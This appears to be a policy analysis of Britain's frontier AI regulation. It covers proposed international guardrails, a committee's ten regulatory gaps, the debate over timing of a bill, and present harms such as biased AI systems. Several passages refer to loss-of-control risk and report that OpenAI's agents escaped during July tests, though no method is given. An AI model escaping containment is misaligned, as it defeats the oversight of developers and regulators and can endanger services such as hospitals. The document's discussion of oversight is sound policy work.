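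The bill could also come to cover control. In October the Cabinet Office said it would explore strengthening the bill and the wider regime against "AI loss of control risk", and look at how to identify and report near misses. But it described the aim as protecting essential services, so the changes might require a hospital to defend itself against an escaped agent without requiring the laboratory to contain the agent. Burnham accepted at the hearing that the bill does not fully address AI, according to Business Quarter.

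### Which guardrails could Britain enforce?

*Guardrails for growth* came out on 18 November, 12 days before Burnham announced his four guardrails. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, nine of which correspond to something Burnham now wants other countries to accept.

| Gap | Closest guardrail | What Britain cannot yet do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | Control | Say when a model is too dangerous |
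| 2. No statutory access to models | Independent verification | Make a developer submit a model for testing |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | Independent verification | Require a check by outsiders |
| 4. Too few controls on internal use, training and containment | Control | Enforce safe conditions for tests inside a laboratory |
| 5. No proof of safety before release | Independent verification | Insist on evidence before a launch |
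| 6. No mandatory incident reporting | Transparency | Make a developer report an escape |
| 7. No power to restrict or halt deployment | Control | Order a developer to stop |
| 8. Too few safeguards for irreversible release | Control; AI as a force for good | Hold back a dangerous open-weight model |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | None | Make sure that victims can get compensation |
| 10. Too little protection for whistleblowers | Transparency | Properly protect staff who report a danger |

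Britain therefore could not enforce control, transparency or independent verification against a frontier developer that refused to cooperate, but it could enforce part of the fourth guardrail. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to break into a computer, with or without AI, and ministers have banned using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent. These laws punish bad actors after they have misused a model, but do not require developers to keep models away from them.

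If OpenAI had run its July tests in London, the AISI could have offered to help but could not have demanded the agents' logs. OpenAI would have had no specific duty to tell the government that its agents had escaped. An engineer who wanted to warn officials would have had to rely on general employment law, which the committee considers too weak for this purpose. If ministers had found out in time, they could have asked the company to stop. OpenAI might well have agreed, but the control principle is supposed to hold "always", including when a company refuses.

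The committee thought that filling the gaps one by one would not be enough, because targeted rules deal only with known risks. It also proposed a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. British employers already have a broad duty of this kind under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which lets inspectors act against a dangerous new machine before anyone has written a rule for it. But a company cannot be sure in advance what such a duty requires. That would be a serious problem in AI, where experts disagree about which precautions work.

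The committee's other proposals were digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models, and international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety. Alongside the report, the committee invited evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to help secure a global convention in 2027. A binding convention is more than Burnham has asked for, and the timetable is very short. The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, and it is not known to have replied by 6 December.

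### Why does the government want an international agreement first?

When MPs asked Burnham whether he would introduce an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter. The government has set no timetable for a bill.

Its main reason is that Britain would be making rules largely for companies based elsewhere. Narayan said in October that no single country could meet the challenge, and that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts the premise, noting that firms based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. If Britain set strict rules for testing, an American company could run the same tests in California, and an agent that escaped there could still reach a British hospital within seconds.

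A recent court case illustrates the problem. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for training an image generator on its photographs. By the trial, Getty had accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain and had dropped that part of its claim, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

Ministers may also fear that regulating AI would slow growth. In a Lords debate in June, before Burnham took office, a peer argued that Britain had hesitated over AI safety because it feared impeding growth and saw European regulation as a warning. The peer added that the government was already legislating across the economy on cyber-security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Byrne's committee, as the title of its report suggests, thinks safeguards would help growth, because people will not adopt technology they do not trust.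 It cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output. Britain could lose that gain if people rejected AI, but the estimates do not measure how much of it a safety law would save.

A better argument for waiting, which ministers have used less, is that the AISI could learn less with legal powers than it does now. Companies show it unreleased models partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds. If an embarrassing result could lead to a fine, their lawyers might tell them to share as little as the law allowed. Other industries have dealt with this problem by separating investigation from enforcement. Britain's air accident investigators, for example, are separate from its aviation regulator, and they investigate to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Parliament could likewise leave the AISI as a research body and give enforcement powers to a different organisation.

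### Should Britain have the powers it wants others to accept?

Burnham wants other governments to ensure that independent experts can check their developers. If an American official asked him which British law gave experts that right, he would have no good answer. The official could reasonably conclude that voluntary cooperation, apparently enough for Britain, was enough for the United States too.

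Britain also has some power over leading AI developers, which weakens the argument that they are beyond its reach. At least one of them, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. Parliament could also require incident reports or outside checks from foreign companies as a condition of selling their models in Britain, as the EU does. The British market is smaller than the EU's, so a company might delay a product in Britain rather than comply. But a company that already meets the European rules would face little extra work if Britain asked for the same documents.

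In his October speech, Narayan recalled that early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that Britain appointed four factory inspectors in 1833. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. That is right, but Parliament also gave the inspectors a legal right to enter the mills. The AISI has no right of entry, although it has far more experts than the factory inspectorate began with.

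Britain could do some of the work without foreign agreement. It could protect whistleblowers at an AI laboratory in London, or require the laboratory to report incidents, without affecting anyone's negotiating position. Narayan has already told companies "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", which could go into a law almost unchanged.

Legislation could also take longer than ministers expect. The government announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in July 2024, introduced it in November 2025 and was still promising to pass it 28 months after the announcement. If ministers announced a frontier AI bill at the Manchester summit in November 2027 and it moved at the same speed, it would still not be law in March 2030, after the next general election. Parliament can act faster in an emergency, and passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week in 2020. But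 by then the accident may have happened, and MPs who legislate in a week have little time to notice mistakes.

Britain could compromise by passing a short law now that gives a regulator powers to obtain access, demand reports and stop a dangerous test. Ministers could set the thresholds later, to match whatever the G20 agreed. Burnham would then have a British example to show other leaders. The main risk is that the Trump administration would treat the law as another attack on American companies, which could damage the negotiations before they had properly begun.

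### Who disagrees, and about what?

Ministers have sometimes seemed unsure how much law Britain already has. At Labour's conference in the autumn, Narayan claimed that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

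John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A company that trains a model on unlicensed material risks being sued by the copyright owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Copyright is also a separate issue from control, because a company that licensed all its training data could still build a model that nobody could stop.

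By 12 October Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary", but had not named a law. Breese said the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. But there is little evidence of an actual cabinet split. On 16 September Byrne wrote to Narayan about the government's approach, and Narayan replied that he had not sent his cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before, only published an article in The Times. No minister is known to have openly called for a frontier AI law against Burnham's wishes.

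Ministers and other Labour MPs openly disagree. Alex Sobel wants a ban on superintelligent AI, and Byrne wants statutory powers. Byrne said "We cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control" when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry. Onwurah asked Narayan in September whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. On 4 December, after Burnham's call, the technology committee's chair called for urgent regulation in response to warnings that AI could threaten the encryption that protects internet traffic (Politics Home, *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair*, 2026).

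The Liberal Democrats have the clearest position of the opposition parties, since Sir Ed Davey's proposed treaty to pause work on superintelligent AI goes well beyond Burnham's plans. The Conservatives' record is mixed. As prime minister in 2023, Rishi Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate" AI, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. But a Conservative peer, Lord Holmes, introduced a bill that year to create an AI authority, and reintroduced it in 2025.

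The Conservative and Reform UK leaderships' views on Burnham's plan to wait for the G20 are harder to establish. The title of Politics Home's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026), published on 4 December, suggests that the parties were still working out where they stood. Byrne's committee has seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives (John Cooper and Alison Griffiths) and two Liberal Democrats (Charlie Maynard and Joshua Reynolds). Its findings may therefore appeal beyond Labour, though they do not commit any party's leaders.

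### Does the focus on loss of control neglect present harms?

Some critics object more to the danger Burnham focuses on than to his caution about legislation. Research into whether a future model might escape does little for people whom existing systems have treated unfairly. When the government renamed the AISI in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security", it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, criticised the decision to leave out bias.

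Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, heard about AI being used to profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, to single out workers for discipline without good reason, and to scan faces in public places without consent. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), found the law "patchy and confused" and called for immediate action.

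The control principle would not prevent most of these harms. A prison can switch off a biased system at any time, and the system may be working as its operators intend, but the people it affects may not know it exists. The independent MP Iqbal Mohamed raised a related problem in a December 2025 debate published by Parallel Parliament (2025). He argued that inspectors can audit a service that people provide, but Britain has no equivalent way to enforce the rules when an AI tool provides it.

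The government emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators in its 20 November reply to the Joint Committee, according to Business Quarter. Those regulators have powers, since an employer who uses AI to discriminate still breaks equality law and a company that misuses personal data can be fined. But the Joint Committee found that no single body coordinates the regulators, so a worker may not know which one to ask for help.

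Both dangers are real, but they compete for ministers' attention and time in Parliament. Some measures would help with both. The Joint Committee complained that large AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, which are often smaller and less able to spot a fault. Liability and redress is one of the ten gaps Byrne's committee listed, and the only one with no counterpart in Burnham's guardrails. If Parliament made developers pay for more of the damage their systems cause, a worker dismissed because of a faulty model and a company attacked by an escaped agent would both have a better chance of compensation.
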